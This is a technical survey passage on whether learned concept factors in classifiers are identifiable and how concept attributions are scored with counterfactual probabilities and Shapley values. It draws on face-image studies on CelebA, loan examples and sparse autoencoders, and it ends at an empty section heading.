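Learned factors are identifiable if any two solutions that fit the data must agree. Usually they need to agree only up to order and scale, because a network trained without labels may list brightness before age or measure age in months rather than years. A later section covers the separate question of whether the data determine counterfactuals about known concepts.

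Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, studied this for the embedding of a trained model, the list of numbers it computes from an input. Their simplest useful theorem comes from linear independent component analysis (ICA) and has three assumptions:

- The K true factors are independent, and each has some variance.
- At most one of them is Gaussian.
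- The embedding is e = Dz, where D is a K × K matrix that can be inverted.

Then any matrix M that makes the entries of Me independent recovers the true factors up to order and scale.

Suppose age and brightness are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that their combinations fill a square. The rotated factors fill the same square standing on one corner, so when s₁ has its largest value, 1.41, s₂ must be 0. This rules out the rotated factors because they are not independent. Stretching the factors, rotating them and undoing the stretching would restore independence, but the new factors would not be linear functions of the true ones, so the third assumption excludes them.

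Independence is hard to defend for factors in pictures of people, because hair turns grey with age. Leemann and colleagues therefore also looked at how factors affect the picture. They assume that, in any given picture, small changes to different factors alter separate sets of pixels, and that the embedding is linear in the factors, as above, and doesn't respond to any other change in the picture. Under these assumptions, directions in the embedding that depend on separate sets of pixels are the true factors up to order and scale, even if the factors are correlated or Gaussian.

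They tested this on computer-drawn scenes in which two of the six factors were correlated. The method based on separate pixels recovered the factors best in 11 of 12 comparisons, scoring between 0.51 and 0.75 in those 11, where 1 is perfect. In one of them, the autoencoder's own factors scored 0.50, and ICA raised this to 0.57 and separate pixels to 0.64. But ICA did better on the embedding of a classifier trained on uncorrelated factors, scoring 0.65 against 0.37 for separate pixels. Choosing the better method therefore requires knowing whether the concepts are correlated, which is hard to find out before we have the concepts.

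In images of faces, the assumption about pixels suits glasses and hair colour, which appear in different places, but not age, which changes both skin and hair, or lighting, which changes almost the whole image.

### Using more than one dataset

Photographs taken or selected under different conditions can also help rule out the rotation. A record of the condition, such as the year, the hospital or the search term used to find the photograph, is called an auxiliary variable.

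In the Gaussian example, somebody might select photographs of people who look about one standard deviation older than average, judging age with an error of variance 1. In that selection, age has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, while the distribution of brightness is unchanged. Age and brightness are still independent, but s₁ and s₂ now have a correlation of −1/3. If we know that the selection used a single factor, we can reject s₁ and s₂.

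Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, proved a general version. They treat each concept as a direction in the latent space. Each dataset after the first is a selection from the same base collection, made by looking for particular values of one or more concepts. To recover n concepts, they assume the following:

1. The map from latent space to inputs is one-to-one and differentiable. It may be highly nonlinear.
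2. The n directions are linearly independent, and at least one selection uses each concept.
3. The errors made in selecting are independent of the latent factors, and are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ².
4. Let M be a table with a row for each selection and a column for each concept, containing 1/σ² where the selection uses the concept and 0 elsewhere. Let B be the same table with each 1/σ² multiplied by the value selected for. M has rank n, and there is a list of weights v for which vᵀM = 0 and every entry of vᵀB is nonzero.
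5. For any two concepts, some selection uses the first without the second, and another uses the second without the first.

Under these conditions, the data determine the value of each concept in each input, up to order, scale and a constant shift. The base collection can have any density, so the concepts may be correlated. Nobody needs to know which selection used which concepts.

For each selection, the logarithm of how much more common a picture is there than in the base collection is a quadratic function of the concept values. We can estimate this function by training a classifier to distinguish the two datasets. The fourth assumption ensures that adding up these functions with the weights v cancels the squares and leaves a linear function that involves every concept.

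To recover n concepts, the theorem requires at least n + 2 datasets, including the base collection, so five concepts need seven. An older proof technique, designed for autoencoders with an auxiliary variable, would need 2n + 1, or eleven. Recovering every latent factor, not just the chosen concepts, usually takes about as many datasets as there are factors, which could be a thousand. In simulations with two to four concepts, the average correlation between recovered and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98.

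The fifth assumption may be the hardest to satisfy with real photographs. If every dataset selected for older people came from an archive of dim old photographs, it would also be selected for dim light, and no analysis of those datasets could separate age from lighting.

### Interventions and pairs

An experimenter can also set a factor directly, for example by photographing people under randomly chosen lighting. Unlike selecting data by a factor's value, intervening on the factor leaves its causes unchanged, so it can help to determine both the learned factors and which of them cause which others.

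Pairs of photographs are often easier to get. Suppose we photograph the same person twice, with the light one standard deviation brighter the second time. Only z₂ changes, by 1. In the rotated version, s₁ rises by 0.71 and s₂ falls by 0.71. If we choose factors so that as few as possible change between the two photographs, we will prefer age and brightness to s₁ and s₂. This works only if the pairs differ in few respects. If people always smiled more in brighter light, smiling and light would appear as one factor.

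Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to text in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They train an autoencoder on differences between embeddings, rather than the embeddings themselves, and require it to describe each difference with few factors. They prove that the factors are identifiable under their assumptions and use them to steer single concepts in a language model's output without labelling each concept.

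### Features inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder applies a similar requirement to single inputs. It approximates a model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers name each direction, or feature, after the inputs that activate it. If most inputs contain only a few concepts, the requirement to use few features can rule out a rotation, since describing the same input would take more of the rotated features.

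In practice, sparsity hasn't been enough to make the learned features repeatable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features recurred when they changed the random seed.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) gives conditions under which two training runs must learn nearly the same features, up to order and sign. Both runs must reconstruct almost every activation with a small error. The features active in any two inputs, taken together, must be nearly perpendicular. Features must occur in varied combinations, so that no two always appear together, and their strengths must vary freely within each combination. The disagreement between the runs shrinks to zero as the reconstruction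 error does.

Agreement on the dictionary isn't enough, because some dictionaries allow two equally accurate descriptions of the same input. Nelson and colleagues compared two runs of a standard autoencoder on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Matched features had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction, but the sets of features that the two runs activated for the same text overlapped by only 40%. So two researchers could have similar lists of concepts and still explain a particular text differently.

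*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes something close to the rotation example in a real network. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2. Most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but as a group they covered nearly the same subspace each time, like different pairs of axes for the same plane. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features. The ambiguity therefore affected mostly minor features in this case.

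Better training can reduce the disagreement. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compute the best combination of features separately for each input, instead of relying on an encoder's quick estimate. They recovered the true features almost perfectly in 16 synthetic settings. On real vision and language models, the average similarity of matched features across seeds was 0.84.

Even repeatable features can divide the world in different ways. In an image model, one feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder responded to beer-related objects in general, while Choi and colleagues' method found five related features, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, says that accurate reconstruction doesn't make a dictionary of features unique, and that correlated or hierarchical concepts can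 support substantially different dictionaries. Someone asking whether a classifier relies on beer bottles has to decide whether to add up the effects of all five features.

### Finding factors by their influence on the model

All these methods look for factors without asking whether the explained model uses them. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, instead look for factors that change the model's output. They train a generator g with two groups of independent factors: a, which should affect the prediction, and b, which covers everything else in the picture. Training maximises

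I(a; ŷ) + λ · D( p(g(a, b)), p(x) )

The first term is mutual information, which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about the prediction. Mutual information usually measures only association, but here a has no causes in the model and is independent of b, so the association equals the effect of intervening on a. The second term is larger when the generated pictures resemble real ones, and λ sets its weight. The method needs the classifier's class probabilities and their gradients, but no concept labels or causal graph.

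To choose the number of factors, the researchers add *b* factors until the pictures stop improving, then convert these into *a* factors one at a time until the influence on the prediction stops growing.

For a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, they used one *a* factor and seven *b* factors. Changing the *a* factor turned 3s into 8s and changed the classifier's answer, while changing the *b* factors altered features such as slant and thickness but not the answer. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, they used two *a* factors and four *b* factors. Replacing an *a* factor with a random value made the classifier much less accurate, but doing the same to a *b* factor made almost no difference.

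These results show that the method separates what affects h from what doesn't. They don't show that an α factor is a concept in the world, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say they aren't trying to match each factor to a meaningful feature. A simple case they analyze illustrates the difference. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the classifier applies a threshold-like curve to a weighted sum of them, the best single α factor points exactly along the classifier's weights.

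When the input is two numbers, age and brightness, the factor this method finds depends on the classifier. If the classifier uses only age, the method finds age and seems to solve the rotation problem. If the classifier gives age and brightness equal weight, the method finds s₁, the factor that makes people older and the light brighter. The photographs are the same in both cases, and a concept in the world shouldn't depend on which classifier we are explaining. An auditor who saw the faces ageing might well name s₁ "age" and report that the classifier relies on nothing else, although half the variance of its weighted sum comes from brightness.

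The factors can also depend on λ. For a classifier that requires two conditions at once, a small λ makes both α factors point in nearly the same direction, while a larger λ makes their directions differ more. Because the method makes its factors independent, it can't represent age and grey hair as separate factors that are correlated in the population.

### What people mean by a name

Even if we have found the factors that produced the photographs, we still have to connect them to words. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes this as a game in which a person has a knob for each concept they understand and watches how the learned factors change as they turn it. If they turn the "age" knob and can see which factor changes and how, they can name that factor "age".

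Marconato and colleagues call learned factors aligned with the person's concepts if each factor depends on only one concept and either rises steadily or falls steadily as that concept increases. The first condition is the same as disentanglement, which isn't enough on its own. A factor that was high for children and old people and low for everyone in between would depend only on age, but if we heard that a high value had raised a prediction, we wouldn't know whether the prediction was about a child or an old person.

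People's concepts may also differ from the causes of the picture. In an example from Marconato and colleagues, an apple's appearance comes from biological processes that few people understand, but nearly everyone understands "red". Recovering the true causes perfectly could therefore produce an explanation that its reader can't use. Readers also differ, so a doctor and a patient may need different concepts for the same scan.

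Training with labels doesn't guarantee that a learned factor matches its concept either. In one example, researchers train a network to extract an object's shape and size from a picture, using labels for both. A second model can sometimes predict the object's position from these two outputs better than chance, which is called concept leakage. If the prediction being explained depended on position, some of the credit could go to "shape" instead.

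### Checks to run before using the name

One inexpensive check is to train the network several times with different seeds and see which factors recur. For each feature, Gerasimov and colleagues calculate

p̂ = (number of other runs with a matching feature) / (number of other runs)

and count two features as matching if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions would almost never be that similar. But the threshold doesn't exclude a mixture of two concepts. The cosine similarity between age and s₁ is 0.71, so they would count as the same feature. It is worth looking at the similarities themselves and at stricter thresholds. If single factors don't recur but the space they cover does, we can report their combined contribution, which is 1 in the rotation example whichever axes a run has chosen.

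Low agreement between seeds is good evidence of a problem, but high agreement is weaker evidence that the factors are right. In synthetic tests, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between seed agreement and recovery of the true dictionary, but they warn that agreement doesn't establish recovery by itself. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular and uncorrelated directions, gives the same answer every time for a given embedding, yet it scored only 0.16 to 0.56 in Leemann and colleagues' tests on correlated factors. If wrinkles and reading glasses always occur together in the photographs, every run may merge them into one factor.

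A small labelled set can expose errors that all the runs share, if it includes unusual combinations. For the rotation example, we could choose 50 photographs in which age and brightness are uncorrelated, and label each photograph with both. A factor that is age should have a correlation near 1 with age and near 0 with brightness, whereas s₁ should have a correlation of about 0.71 with each. With 50 photographs, the standard error of a correlation of 0.71 is about 0.07, so we could easily distinguish s₁ from age. We would need to check all the correlations, because naming each factor after its strongest one would hide the problem.

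We should also check that the factor rises steadily with age, and that among people of the same age it doesn't vary with other things, including concepts we didn't intend to capture. A single summary score is a poor substitute for these comparisons. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

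The same labels can often repair the factors. A linear regression of the age labels on s₁ and s₂ gives age = 0.71 · s₁ + 0.71 · s₂. Doing the same for brightness gives 0.71 · s₁ − 0.71 · s₂. Moving along the age direction changes h by 1 and moving along the brightness direction changes it by 0, which is the correct attribution. This takes few labels because the regression has few weights to estimate. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) develops this approach for factors from causal representation learning. It gives a linear method with a guaranteed limit on the error for a finite number of labels, and a more flexible method whose guarantee holds only as the number of labels grows. If the network has mixed age and brightness in a complicated nonlinear way, a linear regression will fail, and repairing the factors may take as many labels as learning the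 concepts directly.

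## Computing how much a concept mattered

After running the explained model h on the photograph that a changed concept would have caused, we still have to turn its outputs into a score. A concept effect is the difference between h's outputs, which works well when h returns a number. But many classifiers return only a label, and people who ask about a label usually want to know whether it would have been different.

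### Would the label have changed?

Pearl defined three probabilities that answer this question. For the effect of age on a classifier that labels people "young" or "old", they are:

sufficiency = P( labelled "old" under do(old) | young, labelled "young" )

necessity = P( labelled "young" under do(young) | old, labelled "old" )

necessity and sufficiency = P( labelled "old" under do(old) and "young" under do(young) )

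The invented model h = 0.2 · wrinkles + 0.8 · grey hair has a threshold of 0.5, so it labels people old exactly when their hair is grey. As before, half the population is old, 10% of people are grey at any age, 40% go grey with age and 50% never do. Ageing would change the label for 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44 of the young people labelled young, because the 90% who aren't grey include the 40% who go grey with age. Being young would change the label for 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80 of the old people labelled old, because the 50% who are grey include the 40% who went grey with age.

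| Score for age | Question it answers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Average concept effect on the label | How much more common would "old" be if everyone were old than if everyone were young? | 0.40 |
| Probability of sufficiency | How many young people labelled young would h have labelled old, had they been old? | 0.44 |
| Probability of necessity | How many old people labelled old would h have labelled young, had they been young? | 0.80 |
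| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | For how many people does the label follow age both ways? | 0.40 |

Sufficiency helps someone who received one label find out what would have produced the other, while necessity helps them find out whether their label depended on a particular fact. The average effect is simpler for auditing a whole population, but it can hide changes that cancel out. If putting on a hat changed the label from "young" to "old" for a fifth of people and from "old" to "young" for another fifth, the average effect of hats would be 0, while the probability of necessity and sufficiency would be 0.2.

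A change that leaves the label the same does not affect any of these scores. Wrinkles, for example, would get 0 in every row, although they raise the model's output. If h returns a number as well as a label, the effect on both is worth reporting.

### Loans first, then faces

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) uses these probabilities to explain decisions about people described in tables. Its system, LEWIS, computes scores for individuals, subgroups and everyone. It doesn't need an image generator because the columns in such tables already have names. LEWIS reports sufficiency for refused loan applicants, such as Maeve in the paper's illustration, who would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. It reports necessity for approved applicants, such as Irrfan, who would have had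 a 53% chance of refusal with a worse credit history.

Sufficiency and necessity can differ widely for the same attribute. In a set of German credit records, credit history and the state of the applicant's current account had nearly perfect sufficiency but low necessity. Improving either would get most refused applicants approved, but approved applicants usually have several strengths, so losing one rarely leads to a refusal. Age showed the opposite pattern in a model that predicts high incomes. Married people's income figures cover the whole household, and growing older doesn't by itself make anyone married.

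When an attribute has more than two values, LEWIS reports the largest score over all pairs of values. An attribute with ten values therefore has more chances of a high score than one with two, which makes rankings harder to trust when attributes have different numbers of values. LEWIS can also advise a refused applicant by searching for the easiest set of changes whose sufficiency exceeds a chosen threshold.

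In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) applied the scores to photographs. They explained a classifier that labels celebrities as attractive or not, using six attributes and 200 faces from the image generator StyleGAN2. Adding heavy makeup and making the person younger were the changes most likely to turn "not attractive" into "attractive". For simplicity, they assumed that no attribute affects another. In their pictures, however, changing one attribute often changed others too, which they name as a drawback. Their score for makeup may therefore include the effects of other changes the generator made with it.

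### The celebrity face study

Bjøru and colleagues replaced the assumption of independence with a causal graph. They used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, and trained two classifiers with ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. One labels people as young or old, and the other as attractive or not. Both were more than 80% accurate.

To draw the graphs, the researchers used a program to look for dependence between pairs of concepts and a language model to choose the direction of each arrow. They left out arrows where they thought a correlation came from how the photographs were selected. For example, age and gender are correlated in CelebA, but their graph has no arrow between them. In the graph for the age classifier, age affects grey hair and glasses.

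The concept-to-input map is StarGAN, a network that takes a photograph and a list of concept values and redraws the photograph to match the list. During training, other classifiers check that the new picture shows the listed concepts, and the network must also be able to turn the new picture back into the original.

For a single photograph x with prediction ŷ, the probability of sufficiency of changing concept C to c' is

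P( ŷ_do(C = c') = ŷ' | x, ŷ )

where ŷ' is the other label. For a subgroup, such as men whom h labels young, they compute this for each photograph and take the average.

In one example of single-case scores, the classifier correctly labelled a man and a woman as young. Adding glasses changed neither label. Adding grey hair changed the man's label but not the woman's. Making either person old changed the label with probability 1, whether or not the change in age also brought grey hair or glasses.

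### One score worked by hand

For a third person, a young woman with neither grey hair nor glasses, the answer depends on the causal graph. If she had been old, the classifier would have labelled her old with probability 0.121.

The calculation starts with grey hair. Bjøru and colleagues considered all 16 ways in which a person's hair could depend on age and gender, and gave five of them a probability above zero. Two of the five would make this woman grey only in old age. In one (probability 0.071), everyone goes grey with age. In the other (probability 0.003), women go grey with age and men are grey at any age. The two probabilities add up to 0.074. Her hair isn't grey now, which rules out the 0.001 of people who are always grey, and dividing by the remaining 0.999 still gives 0.074 to three decimal places.

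They publish such a table only for grey hair, but we can infer the figure for glasses from the total. If g is the probability that she would have worn glasses had she been old, and hair and glasses have independent noise, then

1 − (1 − 0.074)(1 − g) = 0.121

which gives g ≈ 0.05. The generator drew her as an old woman in all four combinations, and the classifier labelled each picture:

| Picture of her as an old woman | Probability | Label |
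|---|---|---|
| Neither grey hair nor glasses | 0.879 | young |
| Grey hair only | 0.070 | old |
| Glasses only | 0.047 | old |
| Both | 0.004 | old |

The last three rows add up to 0.121. If we treated the concepts as independent, making her old would not change her hair or glasses, so only the first picture would count and the score would be 0.

The purely interventional version, which ignores what the photograph shows about her hair and glasses, gives 0.137. Most of the difference must come from glasses, since the chance of grey hair is almost the same either way. Some people would wear glasses at any age, and her photograph is evidence that she isn't one of them.

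The 0.121 in the first row of the table may be partly due to StarGAN, which generated the picture, rather than to the classifier. Bjøru and colleagues treat "young" as the classifier's mistake because the picture is meant to show an old woman. But if StarGAN drew her with too few signs of age, the classifier may have been right about the picture.

### Scores for groups of photographs

The subgroup scores come from a test set of 2,000 photographs. Among the people whom the classifier labelled young, these are the probabilities that a single change would have been enough to make the label "old":

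| Change | Probability of sufficiency |
|---|---|
| Make the person old | 0.972 |
| Make the hair grey | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove makeup | 0.000 |

Treating the concepts as independent lowers the score for age only slightly, to 0.966. So for most people an older face was enough by itself, and the woman with the score of 0.121 was unusual.

Grey hair had a much larger effect on men (0.580) than on women (0.181). The score was 0.814 among the 43 men who wore glasses and 0.559 among the 476 who didn't. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that glasses strengthen the effect of grey hair, because the men weren't assigned to wear them. Men who wear glasses may look older in other ways, so that less is needed to change their label. The score for women with glasses, 0.400, is based on only 15 photographs.

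Poor picture quality could also account for part of the 0.318 score for grey hair. CelebA has few grey-haired people, so StarGAN had few examples to learn from, and its grey-haired faces look worse than its other pictures. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the man's change of label. The pictures for glasses and makeup went through the same generator and almost never changed the label, so redrawing alone rarely makes someone look old to this classifier, but badly drawn grey hair might.

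Two simplifications could also distort the scores. The framework requires residual factors that are independent of the concepts, but the researchers use the whole photograph as the residual factors, so the generator still has access to the original hair colour when it draws the new one. They also assume that StarGAN replaces all such information, and checked this only by looking at the pictures.

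The other simplification reduces age to two values. When the generator redraws a man of 45 whose label is "young", it tends to move him towards a typical young face, even if the only intended change is a pair of glasses. If the original face was close to the classifier's boundary, this small change in age could alter the prediction, and the method would attribute the difference to the glasses. The generator can also make someone very young look older.

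The graph matters more in the attractiveness study. Among young women without makeup whom the classifier labelled unattractive, adding makeup would have changed the label with probability 0.410. The probability is 0.353 if the concepts are treated as independent. In the graph, makeup affects whether a nose looks pointed and whether eyebrows look arched, and the classifier is more likely to label a face attractive if the nose looks pointed. Changing makeup alone misses this part of the effect because the nose stays the same. Bjøru and colleagues also give ranges for several scores to show how much the scores depend on the exact causal functions they chose.

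### Heat maps and concept vectors

Bjøru and colleagues compared these scores with two widely used methods. They ran Grad-CAM on the age classifier. Grad-CAM finds which areas of a late layer in the network most increase the score for a given label, then marks those areas on the photograph as a heat map. The map highlighted the chin of the man whose label changed with grey hair, and the area around the eyes of the woman shown with him.

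The map marks where the evidence for the current label lies. It can't show that grey hair would have changed the label to "old", because the man's photograph has no grey hair to highlight. Like any map of pixels, it also doesn't show which feature of the chin the classifier used.

For the attractiveness classifier they used TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors, which does use named concepts. It starts by training a simple linear classifier to distinguish pictures with a concept from pictures without it, using the numbers in one layer of the network. This gives a direction v for the concept. TCAV then reports

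the share of pictures x for which ∇g(f(x)) · v > 0

where f computes the layer's numbers from the picture and g computes the score for "attractive" from those numbers. The condition holds if a tiny step in the concept's direction would raise the score. The table compares the results for people whom the classifier labelled unattractive.

| Change | Sufficiency, women | Sufficiency, men | TCAV, women | TCAV, men |
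|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.034 | 0.003 | 0.995 | 0.977 |
| Remove a big nose | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.745 | 0.714 |
| Add a pointed nose | 0.350 | 0.306 | 0.660 | 0.646 |
| Add a smile | 0.242 | 0.181 | 0.642 | 0.588 |
| Add stubble | 0.139 | 0.117 | 0.256 | 0.251 |

Arched eyebrows rank first by TCAV and last by sufficiency. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlation explains this. The TCAV direction comes from real photographs, in which people with arched eyebrows may also differ in other ways that raise the classifier's score, whereas StarGAN is supposed to change only the eyebrows.

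TCAV and sufficiency scores would differ even with a perfect concept direction, because TCAV measures how often a concept raises the model's score, not by how much. In the invented model, a little more wrinkling raises everyone's score, so wrinkles would have a TCAV score of 1 for "old", even though their probability of sufficiency is 0. Ignoring the size of the effect may also explain why TCAV scores for big noses differed little between men and women, while the sufficiency scores differ by a factor of four. The samples also differed slightly, because the sufficiency scores cover only young people.

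Some of the sufficiency scores look doubtful too. The score of 0.139 for adding stubble to young women means that it would make about 14% of the "unattractive" ones attractive, which is odd. The study gives no score for removing stubble from women, presumably because no woman in the sample had any. StarGAN would then have had little data for learning what a woman with stubble looks like, so the score may reflect some other change it made to these faces.

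### When either of two concepts would do

Suppose the woman with the score of 0.121 really were old, with both grey hair and glasses, and the classifier labels her picture "old". Either concept alone is enough to keep the label, so removing only one doesn't change it. Each concept therefore has a necessity of 0, although removing both would change the label. Scores for single concepts would suggest that neither mattered.

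One solution is to look for sets of concepts. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) search for the smallest sets whose removal changes a prediction, and for the smallest sets that preserve it when all the other concepts are removed. For some pictures of ships, keeping "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction. They remove a concept by erasing its direction from the network's internal numbers, so they need neither an image generator nor a causal graph. The drawback is that erasing one concept doesn't change the others as it would in the world. For example, erasing "old" wouldn't change a person's hair from grey to brown.

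Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, consider sets of concepts too, but combine the results into one number per concept. They start with the natural total effect of a set Z. We take the case we want to explain and replace its values for the concepts in Z with those of a random member of the population. The case's own noise stays the same and everything downstream of Z responds:

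NTE(Z) = E[ ŷ as it was − ŷ with the values of Z from a random person ]

The counterfactual Shapley value of a concept is how much this effect grows when the concept is added to the set, averaged over all orders in which the concepts can be added. The arithmetic is the same as for input-level Shapley values.

For the old woman, the label "old" counts as 1 and "young" as 0. Suppose that a tenth of the comparison population has grey hair and a fifth wears glasses, independently of each other. Replacing either concept alone has no effect. Replacing both changes the label to "young" if the random person has neither, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Grey hair and glasses contribute equally to this change, so each gets 0.36.

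Drawing the comparison value at random from the population also gives more credit to unusual causes. In Lee and colleagues' example, a forest fire needed both lightning and oxygen. Nearly every random replacement also has oxygen, so oxygen gets almost no credit. For a single concept with two values, when the concept and the label are both present, the natural total effect equals the probability of necessity times the share of the population without the concept. For an old person labelled old in the first example, the effect is 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40.

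### Telling two classifiers apart

Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of Shapley value, all of which score concepts such as colour or smiling rather than pixels. The observational kind uses only correlations between concepts and predictions. The interventional kind sets the values of concepts directly but averages over the whole population. The counterfactual kind keeps the noise of the individual case being explained.

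A bet on a share price shows how the interventional and counterfactual values differ. Suppose the price is equally likely to rise or fall, and an investor bets on a rise and wins. People who bet on a rise win half the time, as do people who bet on a fall, so the observational and interventional values of the bet are both 0. But on this occasion a bet on a fall would have lost. A random bet would have been on a fall half the time, so the counterfactual value is ½. For a coin toss unrelated to the price, all three values are 0.

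In the first experiment, Lee and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that hue was strongly correlated with the digit. One classifier used the coloured pictures, and the other converted them to grey first. Both were almost perfect on ordinary pictures. When they shifted all the hues halfway round the colour wheel, the first classifier's accuracy fell to 18%, while the second's stayed at 99%.

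The observational values were identical for the two classifiers because both had given the right answer for nearly every ordinary picture. Their predictions had the same correlations with hue and digit, so no score that uses only those correlations could have distinguished them. The interventional values did differ, and hue's value was zero for the colour-blind classifier.

But the interventional values were wrong in a different way. The researchers had made the zeros completely white, so changing a zero's hue does not change the picture. The interventional values still attributed some of the first classifier's predictions on zeros to hue, because they average in hue's effect on other digits. The counterfactual values correctly attributed none of those predictions to hue.

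The second experiment used photographs of faces and two classifiers that predict whether a person's mouth is open. Smiling people often have their mouths open, so a classifier might use the smile as a clue. To prevent this, the researchers trained one classifier on data weighted so that smiling and open mouths were unrelated.

In the causal model, 90% of people open their mouths exactly when they smile, 5% always keep them closed and 5% always have them open. A man who smiles with his mouth closed must be in the 5% who always keep it closed. His smile had no effect on his mouth, and the weighted classifier was trained not to use the smile, so smiling should get no credit for that prediction. The observational and interventional values both assigned it credit. The counterfactual value was indistinguishable from 0 for the weighted classifier and positive for the ordinary one.

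To see whether this was typical, they computed the values for 20 photographs of each combination of smiling and mouth position. For photographs in which the two did not match, the signs of the counterfactual values differed between the classifiers (p < 0.001). The signs of the other values generally did not distinguish the classifiers.

These tests favor the method, because the researchers wrote the causal models and already knew what each classifier used. For the faces, they also avoided having to generate counterfactual images by having the causal model assign each case four CelebA photographs, one for each combination of smile and mouth. The model's definition doesn't require all four to show the same person, so some of the measured effect of a smile could come from other differences between the faces.

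### A credit check that never happened

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is difficult for most of these scores. A bank checks the credit of male applicants but rejects all women without checking theirs. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Most people would blame the rejection on her gender, since the bank never looked at her credit.

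Changing one fact at a time doesn't give this answer. If Alice had been a man, she would have failed the credit check, and if she had been a woman with good credit, she would still have been rejected, so gender and credit both have a necessity of 0. Counterfactual Shapley values don't separate them either. If half of applicants are men and half have good credit, independently, then Alice would get the loan a quarter of the time when both facts are replaced at random, and the two facts get equal Shapley values.

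The scores can even rank gender and credit in the wrong order. In a second version, the bank checks 20% of women and 90% of men. A man who fails the check still gets the loan 5% of the time, and a woman who passes is refused 10% of the time. For a woman with bad credit who was refused, the necessity of gender is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and that of credit is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Part of this error comes from leaving out the known fact that the bank did not check Alice's credit. If we also condition on that fact, the score for credit falls to 0, because better credit would have changed nothing. But the score for gender is still at most 0.05, which seems far too low for a bank that rejects most women without checking their credit.

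Urbaniak and colleagues borrow a remedy from the philosophical theory of actual causation, which allows some facts to stay fixed while others change. If we hold fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check and make her a man, the original bank gives her the loan. No fact that we could hold fixed makes her credit matter in the same way. The theory requires searching every set of facts that might stay fixed, which quickly becomes impractical, so Urbaniak and colleagues average over a random sample of these sets instead. Their score ranks gender above credit.

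The average depends on the probability the analyst assigns to each set, and the method needs a complete causal model of the bank's procedure. The method also measures blame. If Alice were deciding whether to improve her credit before applying to the second bank, the 0.18 would be more useful, since it is how much better credit would raise her chance of a loan.

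## When the data leave the answer open

Sufficiency, necessity and counterfactual Shapley values all depend on what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. To compute them, we need the functions of the causal model, which determine how each kind of person responds to a change. The causal graph shows only which concepts affect which. Even with the right concepts and graph, and unlimited data, several sets of functions may fit equally well and give different scores.

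A score is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. The average effect of a concept on a population is often identifiable even when the effect for one person is not.

### Four kinds of face

*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with smiling and high cheekbones. High cheekbones appear in 30% of faces that aren't smiling and in 60% of faces that are. The graph has an arrow from smiling to cheekbones, and no hidden cause affects both. A photograph shows a smiling man with high cheekbones, and we want to know how likely he would be to have high cheekbones if he had not been smiling.

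A face can respond to smiling in four ways. The table shows three causal models that divide the population differently among these responses. The first two models come from the paper, and the third is an extreme case added for comparison.

| Kind of face | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones whether smiling or not | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0 |
| High only when smiling | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
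| High only when not smiling | 0.12 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Never high | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

In every model, the first two rows add up to 0.60, the share of smiling faces that have high cheekbones. The first and third rows add up to 0.30, the share of non-smiling faces that do. So all three models fit the data perfectly.

The man must belong to one of the first two rows, and he would have kept his high cheekbones only if he belongs to the first. The probability of this is 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.3 in model A, 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5 in model B and 0 in model C. No model that fits the data can put more than 0.30 of the population in the first row, so the answer lies between 0 and 0.5. Every value in that range is possible. (In a version from May 2025, Hwang and colleagues printed 0.2 for model A, although the probabilities they stated give 0.3. The October version corrects this.)

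Suppose a predictor labels a face attractive if it is smiling or has high cheekbones, and it labels this man attractive. If he had not smiled, his label would have depended only on his cheekbones, so the probability that the predictor would still have labeled him attractive is also 0.3, 0.5 or 0, depending on the model. We know the predictor's exact rule, but we still can't say how much his label depended on his smile.

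### Why an experiment doesn't settle it

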